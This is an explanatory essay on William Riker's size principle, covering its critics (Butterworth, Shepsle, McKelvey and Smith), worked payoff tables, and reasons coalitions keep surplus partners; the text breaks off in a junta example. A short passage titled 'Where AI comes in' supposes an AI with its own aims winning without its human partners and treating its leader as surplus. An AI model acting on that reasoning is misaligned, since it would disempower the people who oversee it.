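# Riker's size principle and the removal of surplus partners after a coalition wins

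## What does the size principle say?

The size principle is the claim that when a group wins a contest and divides the winnings among its members, it will be just large enough to win. The American political scientist William Riker (1920–1993) proposed it in 1962, in *The Theory of Political Coalitions*. He argued that any further member would take a share without being needed for the victory.

Suppose five people have a prize of 100 to divide, and any three of them can decide by vote who gets it. Each gets 20 if all five share it equally, but about 33 if only three do. So if the five have agreed to share, any three of them can gain by dropping the other two, who lose exactly what the three gain.

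| Members sharing the prize | Share of each member | Members' total gain over a five-way split | Total loss of those outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 40 | 40 |

A *winning coalition* is a group strong enough, by votes or by force, to decide for everyone. Any three of the five people form one. A group of three is also a *minimum winning coalition*, because it would stop winning if any member left. Four or five people form an *oversized coalition*, which could lose at least one member and still win. A *surplus partner* is a member whose departure would leave the coalition still winning, and *shedding* is the removal of surplus partners after victory, by dismissal, exclusion from the spoils or violence. In the group of five, any one member is surplus, but the group cannot spare them all. Because three are enough to win, some three of the five have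 a reason to drop the other two, but the arithmetic does not determine which two.

The members of a coalition need not be individuals. In *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments*, Damgaard (1969) asked whether "member" should mean a party or a single legislator when parties vote as solid blocks. Suppose three parties hold 45, 30 and 25 of 100 seats. Any two have a majority together and no party has one alone, so all three pairs are minimum winning coalitions if one counts parties. But the pairs hold 75, 70 and 55 seats, so if one counts legislators, every pair has more than the 51 it needs. Damgaard chose to count parties because he considered them the real actors.

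### A theorem and a law

Riker built on the game theory that mathematician John von Neumann and economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, every possible coalition has a *value*, the total its members can secure together and divide among themselves.

Riker drew two statements from this, both quoted in *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026). The first is a theorem about zero-sum games that have many players and allow side payments. If the players are rational and have perfect information, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". The second, which he called a "sociological law", is that in real situations resembling such games, people create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

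The theorem depends on its proof, which other scholars soon disputed. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, held that the proof works only for a very restricted class of games. The law has to be tested against what people do. A perfect proof would not establish it, since politicians may not behave like the players in the model, and a flaw in the proof would not refute it. Because of the word "believe", the law also allows an oversized coalition, which the theorem rules out, as long as its makers thought they needed everyone in it.

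### The conditions

Riker used "a game with many players" to mean one with at least three, because two people have nobody to combine against. He thought a group makes every decision by forming a subgroup that can decide for the whole under rules that all members accept. Members may differ in weight, as parties differ in their number of seats. A *dominant member*, one stronger than all the others combined, can win without a coalition. Riker limited the weights that members could have, and he assumed they were all equal when he worked out the size argument, as Damiani explains.

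In a *zero-sum game*, whatever some players gain, the others lose. Dividing the prize of 100 is zero-sum if each person's result is measured from the 20 that an equal split would give, as in the last two columns of the table. A coalition of everybody is then worth nothing, because nobody remains outside to lose, and this consequence mattered a good deal to Riker. The condition also rules out partners who enlarge the prize. If a fourth person's help raised it from 100 to 140, four people would get 35 each, more than the 33 each that three would get without that help, so the three would have no reason to drop the fourth.

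Much of politics is not zero-sum. People remain in a political community even when some decisions go against them, presumably because they gain something from belonging to it. Riker defended the zero-sum condition for elections and votes, which produce clear winners and losers, and for disputes that the participants experience as pure conflict, whatever the underlying stakes. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale University Press, thought Riker relied too heavily on the condition and that much of the analysis would hold without it.

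*Side payments* are anything of value that one player gives another for joining or staying in a coalition. Leftwich and Laws (2012), in *Riker in the Tropics*, list the kinds Riker had in mind: money, promises about policy or later decisions, flattery and love, and the threat of reprisal. (Shubik objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy and not a payment, but Riker kept it in the book.) Riker assumed that a leader has a limited supply of these to give. Leftwich and Laws point out that an unneeded member therefore takes from the coalition twice, first through the payment that recruits him and again when the members divide the spoils.

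Riker departed from the game theorists of his day, who defined a rational person as one who chose the outcome he preferred, because their definition made every choice rational. He also rejected the idea that politicians maximise power, which he found too vague. "What the rational political man wants, I believe, is to win," he wrote. His formal definition is a little different. It says that where two courses of action lead to different amounts of money, power or success, some participants will choose the one with the larger payoff. He said "some" because he thought it enough that institutions such as markets and elections reward the people who behave this way, so that those people shape the outcome. The size principle depends on the formal definition. People who only want to win have no reason to prefer a narrow victory to a broad one, so the principle has to assume that people want as much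 as possible from winning.

Perfect information means that every player knows the moves the others have made. To show what happens without it, Riker imagined 101 players, divided into two loyal blocs of 48 and five unattached players. A majority is 51, so each bloc needs three of the five. A bloc could stop at three if it could see how each of the five was moving. Riker argued that a bloc without this information does better to make offers to four or five of them in case some join the other side, and so may finish with 52 or 53 members. He concluded that people with worse information will aim for larger coalitions. The example does not prove this, and Damiani objects that Riker never showed why a bloc should spread its offers over four people when it could make better offers to three.

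### Riker and Downs

Riker presented his theory as an improvement on that of Anthony Downs, who had applied economic reasoning to political parties in 1957 in works including the article *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. Downs's politicians care about holding office. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001) write in their memoir of Riker, *William Harrison Riker*, that such politicians therefore seek as much support as possible and do not worry about the concessions they make to get it. Riker's politicians do worry about concessions, because they want to control what the government hands out. Every supporter has a claim on it, so they want only as many supporters as they need to govern.

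If a party needs 51 per cent of the vote, a leader of the kind Downs describes would welcome 70 per cent, while a leader of the kind Riker describes who was sure of 51 would see the other 19 points as a waste of resources. Downs also thought that rival parties may both gain by staying vague about their positions during a campaign. Riker thought that a party has reason to be vague only on issues that matter to voters whose preferences it cannot determine.

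Much of this disagreement depends on what the winners receive. Extra voters don't reduce the prize if it is office itself, held by one person or one party. But when the winners must divide a budget, a set of ministries or a conquered territory, each additional partner with a claim reduces the others' shares. A politician may face both situations in turn, seeking every vote during a campaign and then dividing a fixed number of posts with allies.

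### Forming small and shrinking later

Riker's argument leads to two predictions that people often confuse. The first is that coalitions have no more members than they need at the moment of victory. The second is that when a coalition wins with partners to spare, its leaders will remove some of them. Either prediction could hold without the other. For example, leaders who cannot count their supporters exactly may recruit too many while the outcome is in doubt, and Leftwich and Laws find a suggestion in Riker's book that such leaders will cut "minor" members once victory is secure. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, similarly separates the claim that a bigger coalition is not always stronger from the claim that a coalition above the minimum size does better by expelling members, and the second prediction depends on the claim about expulsion.

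Riker thought that whether a coalition shrinks after winning was a better test of his principle than its size when it forms, because its leaders may lack information at that point. If a coalition starts with more members than it needs, a defender of the principle can say its leaders were unsure of their support, while a critic can attribute a coalition of exactly the minimum size to chance or to motives other than those Riker proposed. Damgaard, following the political scientist E. W. Kelley, adds that Riker's conditions probably never hold alone, so nobody observes a pure case. Riker also doubted that experiments on small groups would reveal much about zero-sum conflict, and he thought experiments on large groups were probably impossible.

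Riker proposed testing the principle by watching leaders who know that they have more partners than they need. The clearest case is a coalition that includes everybody, because its leaders cannot doubt that they have enough support. Riker wrote that if the size principle describes how people behave, such leaders will make "strenuous efforts" to shrink the coalition towards the minimum, and that if they do not, "the principle is proved false". He then looked for historical cases, including Andrew Jackson's trimming of a party to which nearly every American politician of the 1820s claimed to belong.

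This is a fairer test than measuring a coalition's size on the day of victory, but coalitions also shrink because partners quarrel and leave. Riker himself observed that quarrels over the spoils grow sharper once outside pressure eases. Shrinkage counts in his favour only when the remaining partners tried to get rid of those who left, which they can do without expelling anyone. In Riker's account, nineteenth-century party leaders found that they could not satisfy every interest in an overgrown party, so they chose the one they favoured and let the offended leave. He thought they acted as the size principle would lead one to expect, though he did not suppose they had worked it out themselves.

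### Where AI comes in

The size principle bears on artificial intelligence because it depends on how many partners a winner needs, and AI could change that number. Rulers have needed soldiers, officials, engineers and workers because nobody can fight, administer and produce alone. If an AI could do that work, partners whom a winning coalition once needed would become surplus, even if they were no weaker or less loyal than before. Who becomes surplus depends on whose aims the AI pursues. An AI that serves one leader adds to that leader's strength, perhaps enough to make the leader a dominant member, and the coalition could then do without the leader's other human allies. An AI with its own aims is itself a member of the coalition, and if it can win without any of its human partners, the leader is surplus too.

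## Does the argument for expelling surplus members hold?

The case for expulsion is simple arithmetic when five people divide a prize of 100, but Riker tried to prove his principle for every zero-sum game with side payments. In *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*, Damiani finds the proof verbal, hard to follow and not rigorous enough to be a theorem. Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory Riker was using, read the manuscript for Princeton University Press and advised against publishing it. He thought even its outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Riker offered a simpler proof in 1966, and between 1971 and 1977 he and his critics argued over the principle in the *American Political Science Review*.

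### How value changes with size

Riker called a winning coalition "unrealizable" if its value was so low that rational members would reject it for an immediately available alternative. To identify such coalitions, he considered whether a coalition's value could fall with every new member beyond the minimum winning size, stay flat, or rise to a peak and then fall.

A game with five equal players can take any of the three shapes. Any three of the players A, B, C, D and E can form a winning coalition. All five together are worth 0, as in every zero-sum game. In this example, a player who stands alone against the other four loses 20, so a coalition of four is worth 20. Only the value of a coalition of three remains open, and it cannot exceed 40, because the two losers can always stand alone and lose 20 each.

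| Shape | Value of three | Value of four | Value of five | Equal share among three | Equal share among four | Riker's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Only three can last |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 | 5 | Only three can last |
| Rising, then falling | 10 | 20 | 0 | 3.3 | 5 | Five cannot last |

(Even the flat shape drops to 0 at the end, once everybody has joined.)

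In the first two rows, Riker concluded that only the minimum size is realizable. In the third, he ruled out only coalitions beyond the peak, which leaves a gap between his derivation and his theorem. A coalition of four in that row is oversized, yet its members would be foolish to expel anyone, because their shares would drop from 5 to 3.3. Riker also had an argument for rising values, but it was not mathematical. Riker (1977) notes in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* that his 1973 textbook with Peter Ordeshook described it as "organizational".

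Members care about their own shares, so they may gain by expelling a partner even if he adds to the coalition's total value. If three players were worth 18, a fourth would raise the total to 20 but cut each equal share from 6 to 5, and the three would do better without him. The threshold in this game is a value of 15 for three players, at which each member gets 5 in a coalition of either size. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, likewise noted a case in which the size principle still holds although value may rise with size.

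### Paying to stay

The political scientist Robert Butterworth (1971), Riker's first serious critic, challenged him on the falling shape, where Riker's argument looks strongest. Butterworth's paper, *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, used the numbers in the first row of the table.

Suppose A, B, C and D have won and share their 20 equally, while E loses 20. If A, B and C expel D, they win 30 and get 10 each, a gain of 5 apiece. D joins E on the losing side, and together they lose 30. If they split the loss evenly, D falls from 5 to −15, a loss of 20, while A, B and C together gain only 15. The other 5 goes to E, whose loss falls from 20 to 15 because D now shares it.

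D can therefore bargain to stay by offering A, B and C 6 each. He gives up 18 out of a share of 5 and ends at −13, while the others end at 11. The four payoffs add up to 20, the value of a coalition of four. A, B and C prefer 11 to the 10 they would get by expelling D, and D prefers −13 to −15. E is worse off than if D were expelled, because he stays at −20 instead of rising to −15.

A coalition of three players is worth 10 more than a coalition of all four, so A, B and C together gain 10 by expelling D, plus whatever D was receiving. If D was paying them instead, they lose his payments when he goes. They therefore gain from expelling him unless he pays them at least 10 in total.

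| D receives | A, B and C each receive | Change for each of them if they expel D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | +5 |
| 0 | 6.7 | +3.3 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 |
| −13 | 11 | −1 |
| −15 | 11.7 | −1.7 |

Hardin traced the flaw in Riker's proof to the step where the coalition expels surplus members. A coalition may be worth more without a member, but the others would still lose by expelling him if he transfers more than the difference to them. In Hardin's example, three members receive 26 each and a fourth stays in with a payoff of −28.

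Butterworth proposed replacing Riker's principle with the "maximum number of positive gainers" principle, which limits how many players can come out ahead but not how large the coalition can be. Shepsle notes that the economist William Vickrey had stated an earlier version for a slightly different class of games. In Butterworth's example, D stays in the winning coalition, but he pays for his place and gets no share of the winnings. Exclusion from the spoils is one form of shedding, so the example counts heavily against Riker's claim about size but much less against the broader idea that winners stop sharing with people they don't need.

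### Riker's reply

Riker replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comment on Butterworth* (1971). According to Damiani, he objected that payoffs of 11 each give A, B and C a total of 33, although three players are worth only 30 under the rules of the game.

The objection fails if taken literally, because a coalition's value does not limit what its members can receive with someone else's help. Here D helps by contributing 13, and the five payoffs (11, 11, 11, −13 and −20) sum to zero, as they should.

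But the argument has some merit. If A, B and C receive 33 between them, D and E together lose 33, although two players who combine need lose only 30. E can therefore tempt D to leave the coalition. If D and E then divide their loss as −12 and −18, both do better than before, and A, B and C drop back to 30. Shepsle thought Riker came close to an important point when Riker noticed the tension in a coalition that receives more than it is worth.

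E's competition leaves very little of the bribe. D must end at exactly −10, because E can lure him out if he gets less and the others gain by expelling him if he gets more. A, B and C then get 10 each whether or not D stays, so they have no reason to expel him or to keep him.

### Losers who gain by combining

D could offer a bribe only because two losers do better together than apart, losing 30 as a pair and 40 if each stands alone. Frohlich (1975) generalized this in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*. He showed that in the kind of game Riker treated, one can expect minimum winning coalitions and no others only if the players left outside gain nothing by forming coalitions among themselves. Otherwise, larger coalitions are possible.

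Changing one number shows why. If the pair loses 40 instead, a coalition of three is worth 40, or 13.3 each, and D gets −20 if the other three expel him. D would have to accept less than −20 to stay and leave each of the others with more than 13.3. That is worse for him than expulsion, so no bribe can make all four better off than they would be if he were expelled.

Under Hardin's equivalent condition, Riker's argument guarantees minimum coalitions in a game of equals if and only if every member of a losing coalition gets no more than he could secure alone. Hardin accepted the proof only for these few games, and he cited votes in the US House of Representatives as evidence that the House does not usually play one of them.

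The class is mathematically restricted, but it includes the division of 100, where each loser gets nothing and gains nothing by joining the other loser. The winners' gains over an equal split are 40 for three players and 20 for four, and with these values the bribe fails. D could offer to give up his whole share, but the other three would then have 33.3 each, exactly what they get by expelling him. Riker's conclusion is therefore well supported where winners take everything and an expelled partner has nothing of his own to pay with. It weakens when the losers keep something they can protect better together, such as territory or a blocking vote. Frohlich suggested that such differences between legislatures might explain some of the variation in cabinet size.

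### Who is the fourth player?

So far D has accepted being the one expelled, but the game doesn't require him to. He can invite two of the others to leave with him instead of paying all three to keep him. Suppose D is at −13 and A and B are each at 11. D can propose a coalition with A and B, worth 30, in which they get 12 each and he keeps 6. All three gain, while C is left out.

Shepsle made this point about E in *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), his rejoinder to Butterworth. A player who faces a loss of 20 but could expect to gain 10 as one of three winners has 30 points to bargain with, and he can use them to get something better than a reduced loss.

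C can use the same method. He is now at −15, but he can offer A 13 instead of 12 and D 9 instead of 6, and keep 8. That removes B, who can then start the bidding again. Nothing in the rules of the game ends the bidding, so it stops only when three players make an agreement they cannot escape or time runs out.

When the players are equal, then, no one can be identified as surplus in advance. Four members can form four different groups of three, and each member belongs to three of those groups. The surplus member is whoever is left out when the bargaining stops. A theory that predicts a coalition of three predicts its size but not its members, so a member of a coalition of four cannot use it to learn whether he is safe.

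This uncertainty gives all four a reason to stay together. If one member is to be expelled and each is equally likely to be chosen, each has a three-in-four chance of 10 and a one-in-four chance of −15, which averages 3.75. Sharing equally among four gives each 5 for certain. Before they know who would be expelled, all four would therefore do better to sign a binding promise to expel nobody. Without that promise, any three who reach an agreement first gain by expelling the fourth. In the division of 100, the reason to stay together disappears for people who don't mind risk, because a three-in-four chance of 33.3 averages 25, the same as a quarter share.

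### What counts as a stable outcome

If every arrangement is open to a better offer, it is unclear what it means for one to last. Shepsle argued that this was the main problem with the exchange between Riker and Butterworth, since neither had said what would make an outcome stable. Game theorists call a rule for determining which outcomes are stable a *solution concept*, and Shepsle thought that nobody could say anything general about coalition size without first choosing such a rule.

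Shepsle began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's own concept, the *stable set*. One division of gains and losses beats another if some coalition can secure its part of the first and all its members prefer it. In a stable set, no division beats another, and every division outside the set is beaten by one inside it. For Butterworth's game, Shepsle used the set of divisions in which three players gain 10 each and the other two share a loss of 30, each losing between 10 and 20.

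This set does not determine the size of the coalition. Every division in it is consistent with a winning coalition of three, and every division sums to zero, which is what all five are worth together. A coalition of four fits only if D loses 10 and E loses 20, because A, B, C and D then receive the 20 that four can secure. If D loses 15, the same four receive only 15 and could do better. The division that fits a coalition of four is also the one that survives when D bribes the winners and E bids against him. Whether an oversized coalition of four can last in this game therefore depends on whether anything rules it out.

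Shepsle drew on the *bargaining set*, a solution concept published in 1964 by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which players defend their shares against one another's threats. Suppose A, B and C each have 10, while D and E each have −15. A might object to C's share by threatening to form a coalition with B and D that pays A 14, B 11 and D 5. C can counter this threat by forming a coalition with B and E that pays B the same 11, E 9 and C his original 10. A division is stable in this sense if every objection can be countered in this way.

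Shepsle found that the exceptional division fails his own version of this test. The only divisions in the stable set that pass are those in which three winners share the gain equally and two losers share the loss equally. He also argued, though he found this less compelling, that a handful of exceptions among infinitely many possible divisions would almost never come about by chance. He concluded that in the bare game, some forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but do not hold them there. With further assumptions about what players intend and can do, he expected minimum coalitions in all but the most extreme cases.

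Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith described two faults in Shepsle's proof in an unpublished 1975 comment, which Damiani summarises. Shepsle treated the bargaining set as part of the stable set, which is true only under certain conditions. He also let players object to the shares of people outside their own coalition, which the theory does not allow. McKelvey and Smith still thought he was on the right track, and they found a much shorter way to prove the result.

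They required that every subgroup inside an existing coalition receive at least what it could secure alone. In Butterworth's game this rules out a coalition of four, however its members divide the 20. The four members can form four groups of three. Each member belongs to three of these groups, so the groups' receipts add up to three times 20, or 60. But each group could secure 30 alone, for a total of 120, so at least one group must be getting less than it could by leaving. If the four share equally, every group of three receives 15. If D has bribed his way in, A, B and C together receive 33, but each of the three groups that include D receives only 9. D can therefore stop paying and recruit two of the others to leave with him.

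The same counting works for any game with equal players in which a coalition larger than the minimum is worth less per head, as with 20 among four compared with 30 among three. (The formula in a footnote of Damiani's history has this inequality the wrong way round.) McKelvey and Smith proved that a winning coalition in such a game has the minimum size if it meets their requirement. They also proved that if every winning coalition is worth the same amount, whether or not the players are equal, a winning coalition that meets the requirement is either minimal or has members who would do just as well outside it. In these games, a surplus partner can therefore stay only if he gains nothing by staying.

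This is a sound proof of something close to Riker's theorem, but it relies heavily on the requirement that no coalition holds together when some of its members could do better alone. Assuming this is almost the same as assuming that surplus partners are removed. Shepsle accepted in his rejoinder that the size principle follows immediately from the requirement, and credited McKelvey with pointing this out to him. Game theorists do not have to accept the requirement, however. Aumann and Maschler imposed it in their early work on the bargaining set, and later work relaxed it. Damiani concludes that once the principle had a full set of axioms, it lost much of its simplicity and of the predictive power Riker had claimed for it.

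The requirement also protects winners only from one another. E can still bid for two of A, B and C. If every group of three had to receive 30, including groups that mix winners with losers, no division could qualify, because the gains and losses of all five sum to zero. A minimum winning coalition passes McKelvey and Smith's test because it contains no smaller winning group, but it can still lose members to an outsider who makes a better offer. An equal division among the winners is also stable in the more general bargaining set that Schofield studied, but that result does not determine who the winners are either.

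### When expulsion follows

Riker's theorem is false as originally worded, because Butterworth's game meets his conditions and a coalition of four can survive in it under at least one recognised solution concept. A narrower claim does hold, which is that the remaining members benefit from expelling a surplus partner when each gets more without him, after counting his contribution and the cost of removing him. In the coalition of four that shares equally, A, B and C together receive 15 and could secure 30, so they gain by expelling D if doing so costs them less than 15. Shepsle noted that the costs of forming and negotiating a new coalition can keep a division stable even when some groups receive less than they could secure.

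The argument also requires that the surplus partner be unable to keep his place by bribing the others. He cannot do so when losers gain nothing by combining, as in a plain division of spoils, and he may also be unable to when nobody believes his offer. D's bribe is a promise to go on accepting a loss. If he can stop paying once the danger has passed, A, B and C would be unwise to give up a certain 10 for a promised 11. Riker and his critics assumed that players keep such bargains.

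Even then, to expel D, A, B and C must find one another, agree on the division and bind themselves to it before D makes two of them a better offer. If the members are equals, any of the four might lose this competition, but there need not be one when a strong member can replace any of several weaker partners.

The argument also depends on whether people who leave the coalition remain players. In Riker's game, D joins the losers but remains a player, so a winning coalition still needs three members and stops shrinking at that size. Sonin and two co-authors later modelled a society in which the winners eliminate the losers by force. A group of survivors then needs only enough strength to defeat the other survivors, and it can begin another round of elimination.

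## Why would a winner keep more partners than it needs?

A partner whose votes or strength are surplus may still be useful in ways that the arithmetic of expulsion leaves out. He may cover for a member who fails to turn up, make the others more expensive for a rival to buy off, or keep two colleagues from turning on each other. Each of these uses depends on dropping one of Riker's conditions. Some end when the coalition wins, while others begin only then.

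### Uncertainty about support

Riker gave the first reason in his example of 101 players, in which a bloc that needs three more members makes offers to four or five. Each bloc has a fund for these offers, one larger than the other, and an unattached player is paid only if he joins the winning side. Damiani notes that Riker argued this in words, without a defined model, but a hypothetical calculation shows why a bloc might make extra offers. If each unattached player accepts with a probability of 80 per cent, whatever the others do, the bloc has a 51 per cent chance of gaining at least three members from three offers, 82 per cent from four and 94 per cent from five. If more than three accept, the bloc has more members than it needs.

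| Offers made | Chance that at least three accept | Chance of ending with more than 51 members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 82% | 41% |
| 5 | 94% | 74% |

A bloc that approaches all five almost always wins, and about three times in four it wins with members to spare. If it made better offers to only three people, as Damiani suggested, each would have to be 98 per cent likely to accept for the bloc to do equally well. Dividing the money for five offers among three people raises each offer by only two-thirds, and whether that is enough depends on the people. If it is, the bloc should aim for exactly 51, so poor information doesn't necessarily lead to large coalitions.

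Evidence could contradict Riker's general rule that worse information leads to larger coalitions, but a test would need a measure of what leaders knew that doesn't depend on the size of the coalition they built. Riker thought the rule might explain "critical elections", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for elections in which voters become unusually involved and new alignments form, because leaders know less about their own support in such elections.

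This reason relaxes only the condition of perfect information, and it explains better why a winner recruits extra partners than why it keeps them. After the count, a bloc of 53 knows it has two members to spare, and it has a reason to keep them only if it expects to be unsure again. Weak party discipline is one such case, which Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, mentions among the common explanations for surplus parties in government. A prime minister whose own legislators may rebel needs a margin at every vote.

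### Outbidding a rival

A leader who knows exactly where everyone stands may still want extra partners if a rival is trying to buy partners away. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, studied two buyers who bid for votes in turn, where the loser always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. They found that the cheapest winning coalition is then usually larger than a bare majority.

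Suppose nine legislators do not care how they vote, and a bill needs five votes to pass. A lobby wants to pass the bill, and a rival will spend up to 10 to stop it. The lobby makes its offers first. The rival sees them and then makes its own, and any legislator with no offer from the lobby votes with the rival.

If the lobby pays only five legislators, the rival has to win back just one and can spend its whole budget of 10 on the cheapest. The lobby must therefore pay each of the five at least 10, or 50 in all. If it pays a sixth, the rival has to win back two and has only 5 to spend on each.

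| Legislators the lobby pays | Number the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 18 |

The payments to legislators have to be equal. Fehrler and Schneider (2019) explain in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* that a rival would ignore the expensive legislators and buy the cheap ones, so any money that makes one legislator more expensive than the rest is wasted.

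Extra votes are cheap in this example because the legislators don't care how they vote. If each legislator instead prefers the rival's side and wants a further sum to vote against it, the lobby must pay that sum to every member it buys. Buying all nine is then cheapest as long as the sum is below 2. Buying eight is cheapest between 2 and 3.3, seven up to 6.7, and six up to 20. A bare majority is cheapest only when the sum exceeds 20, which is twice the rival's whole budget.

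Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when minimum and universal coalitions form in this game, and showed that Groseclose and Snyder had misstated one of the conditions for a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction and repaired their result with an extra assumption. They still thought that minimum winning coalitions should be rare when people buy votes, and that Banks's paper further supported this view.

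Moving first is a serious disadvantage in this model. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, show that when legislators are indifferent, the first lobby needs a fixed multiple of its rival's budget to win, and that this multiple depends only on the voting rules. The multiple is 1.8 in the example above, so a first lobby willing to spend 15 would make no offers and lose to a rival willing to spend only 10.

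Critics have asked why anyone would accept this order of play. Fehrler and Schneider cite the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who saw nothing to stop the second lobby from approaching legislators at the same time as the first. Groseclose and Snyder defended the order on the grounds that supporters of the status quo can wait to see what reformers propose, and that a coalition that must last several sessions can be attacked in each one. The advantage of moving last disappears if both sides can keep raising their offers. Le Breton and Zaporozhets describe a game of this kind, with fixed budgets and indifferent legislators, in which the lobby with more money wins.

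Fehrler and Schneider tested the original version in an experiment. People played the two lobbies, and the experimenters fixed the seven legislators' responses in advance. The lobbies bought supermajorities, whose size varied with the circumstances mostly as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate about the number and size of the bribes. When both lobbies had to make their offers at the same time, most of these patterns remained, but the theory predicted behaviour less well.

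Buying an extra vote can save money even when there is no rival. In an example from *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a proposal needs two votes out of three, and each member would lose an amount between 0 and 1, known only to him, if it passed. If the buyer pays two members, each knows that the proposal fails without him, so the buyer must offer each 1, for a total of 2, to be certain of both. If the buyer pays all three, a member's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so he can take the money and expect that his vote probably made no difference. An offer of just over 0.3 to each member is then enough, for a total of about 0.9.

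Groseclose and Snyder's lobby, like Riker's leader, wants to spend as little as possible. Their coalitions differ in size because Riker's extra partner takes a share of a fixed prize, while the lobby's extra partner lowers the price of all the others. The model relaxes the assumption that a bargain, once struck, is safe from a better offer. Under it, the winner has a reason to keep surplus partners only while a rival has something to spend. If the rival's budget falls from 10 to 1, the cost of all nine partners falls from 18 to 1.8. If victory has destroyed the rival, nobody is left to buy members away, and the surplus partners no longer protect the coalition.

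### Protection against one's own partners

A threat can also come from inside the coalition, and this threat grows after victory, when the winners have something to lose. In the earlier example of three parties with 45, 30 and 25 of 100 seats, suppose the largest governs with the second. If the second leaves, the government falls. Crombez borrows the political scientist Gregory Luebbert's argument that this permits "a kind of blackmail". A dissatisfied partner can leave at any time, so the largest party must either make concessions or renegotiate the whole agreement.

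If the third party is also in the cabinet, the government keeps 70 seats if the second party leaves and 75 if the third leaves, so neither can bring it down alone. The third party will want ministries of its own. If those ministries are worth 10 to the largest party, it should still give them up whenever the second party could otherwise extort concessions worth more than 10.

In Crombez's model of this argument, a partner can withdraw after the government takes office and call a vote of no confidence. If the government has only two parties, the withdrawal ends it, and any of the three parties in the model may then get the chance to form the next one. If it has all three, the largest party can reshuffle the cabinet before the vote and carry on with the remaining partner. Each smaller party expects the other to stay, so neither has a reason to leave first.

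The protection works only against partners who leave one at a time. The two smaller parties in the example hold 55 seats together, so the coalition can spare either one but not both. Crombez acknowledges that the largest party's threat to go on without one of them might not be credible if the two could form their own government before it had time to reshuffle.

Crombez's model implies that the party leading a government takes on surplus partners when it is weak. A large party near the political centre can win support easily, perhaps without even giving its partners ministries, because they would get few concessions from anyone else. A smaller party further from the centre would have to make large concessions to a single partner, so it does better to take two, because each limits what the other can demand. Crombez found support for this pattern in eleven parliamentary democracies.

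Smaller parties may have their own reasons to like an oversized government. Tuttnauer suggests in *Supersize me* that a party in such a government can hold ministries and still let its legislators occasionally vote against the government, because the government survives without them. That would make a surplus place attractive to a party that disagrees with some of what the government does.

Spare partners can also protect a bargain that takes several votes to complete. Legislators often trade votes, one supporting another's project today in return for support tomorrow. Suppose each of five legislators wants a project worth 10 to him, each project costs each of the five 2 in taxes, and a project needs three votes to pass. If three legislators trade votes, each gains 10 and pays 6 in taxes for the three projects, which leaves him with 4. If four trade, each is left with 2, and if all five trade,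 nobody gains anything. The coalition's value therefore falls as it grows, and Riker concluded that in such cases only a coalition of three can last.

But the legislature votes on the projects one after another. Suppose A, B and C have made a deal, and C's project comes last. By then, A and B already have their projects. If A votes no, C's project fails and A saves 2 in taxes. C expects this, so he has no reason to vote for the first two projects, and the deal fails before the first vote.

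With D in the deal as well, every project has four supporters and needs three. A saves nothing by deserting alone, since the project passes without him, and even a small penalty for disloyalty will keep him in line. Each of the four ends with 2, which is less than the 4 that three could have had if they trusted one another, but more than the nothing they get without a deal. D is surplus on every single vote, and yet the others need him. (Two deserters could still wreck the bargain, and a fifth member would protect it against them, but only by using up all the gains.)

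Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, reached a similar conclusion with a much fuller model, in which the legislature also chooses its own voting rule. Members have reason to want everyone included before vote trading starts, since any of them might be left out, but to exclude whomever they can once it is under way. Coalitions of any size from the bare minimum to the whole chamber can form, depending on the circumstances and the rule. Carrubba and Volden called these coalitions "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to keep people cooperating. As in Riker's theory, members want no more partners than they need, but they need enough to carry out the bargain as well as to win a vote.

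Both arguments relax the assumption that partners keep their promises. They can also explain why a leader keeps surplus partners for years, since partners can desert as long as the coalition has business to do. Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, compared five theories using data on 24 countries from 1955 to 1998. The evidence best fitted their own theory, that oversized governments form where bargains are harder to maintain. It gave mixed support to Crombez's claim about small and extreme leading parties, and none to the theory that governments add parties to secure a majority in an upper house.

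### Fear of being next

In all these cases, a member who loses his place goes into opposition and can come back. Sonin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Georgy Egorov studied what happens when the winners can eliminate people for good. Their simplest example is a junta of three officers with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any group can remove the others if its combined power is greater, and the survivors divide everything in proportion to their power.

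Any two of the three officers are stronger than the third, so each is surplus. While all three remain, they receive shares of 25, 33 and 42 per cent. Removing one would raise the shares of the other two, but whichever two survived, the stronger could then remove the weaker.

| Survivors of the first purge | Their shares | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 43% and 57% | 4 removes 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5% and 62.5% | 5 removes 3 |
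| 4 and 5 | 44% and 56% | 5 removes 4 |

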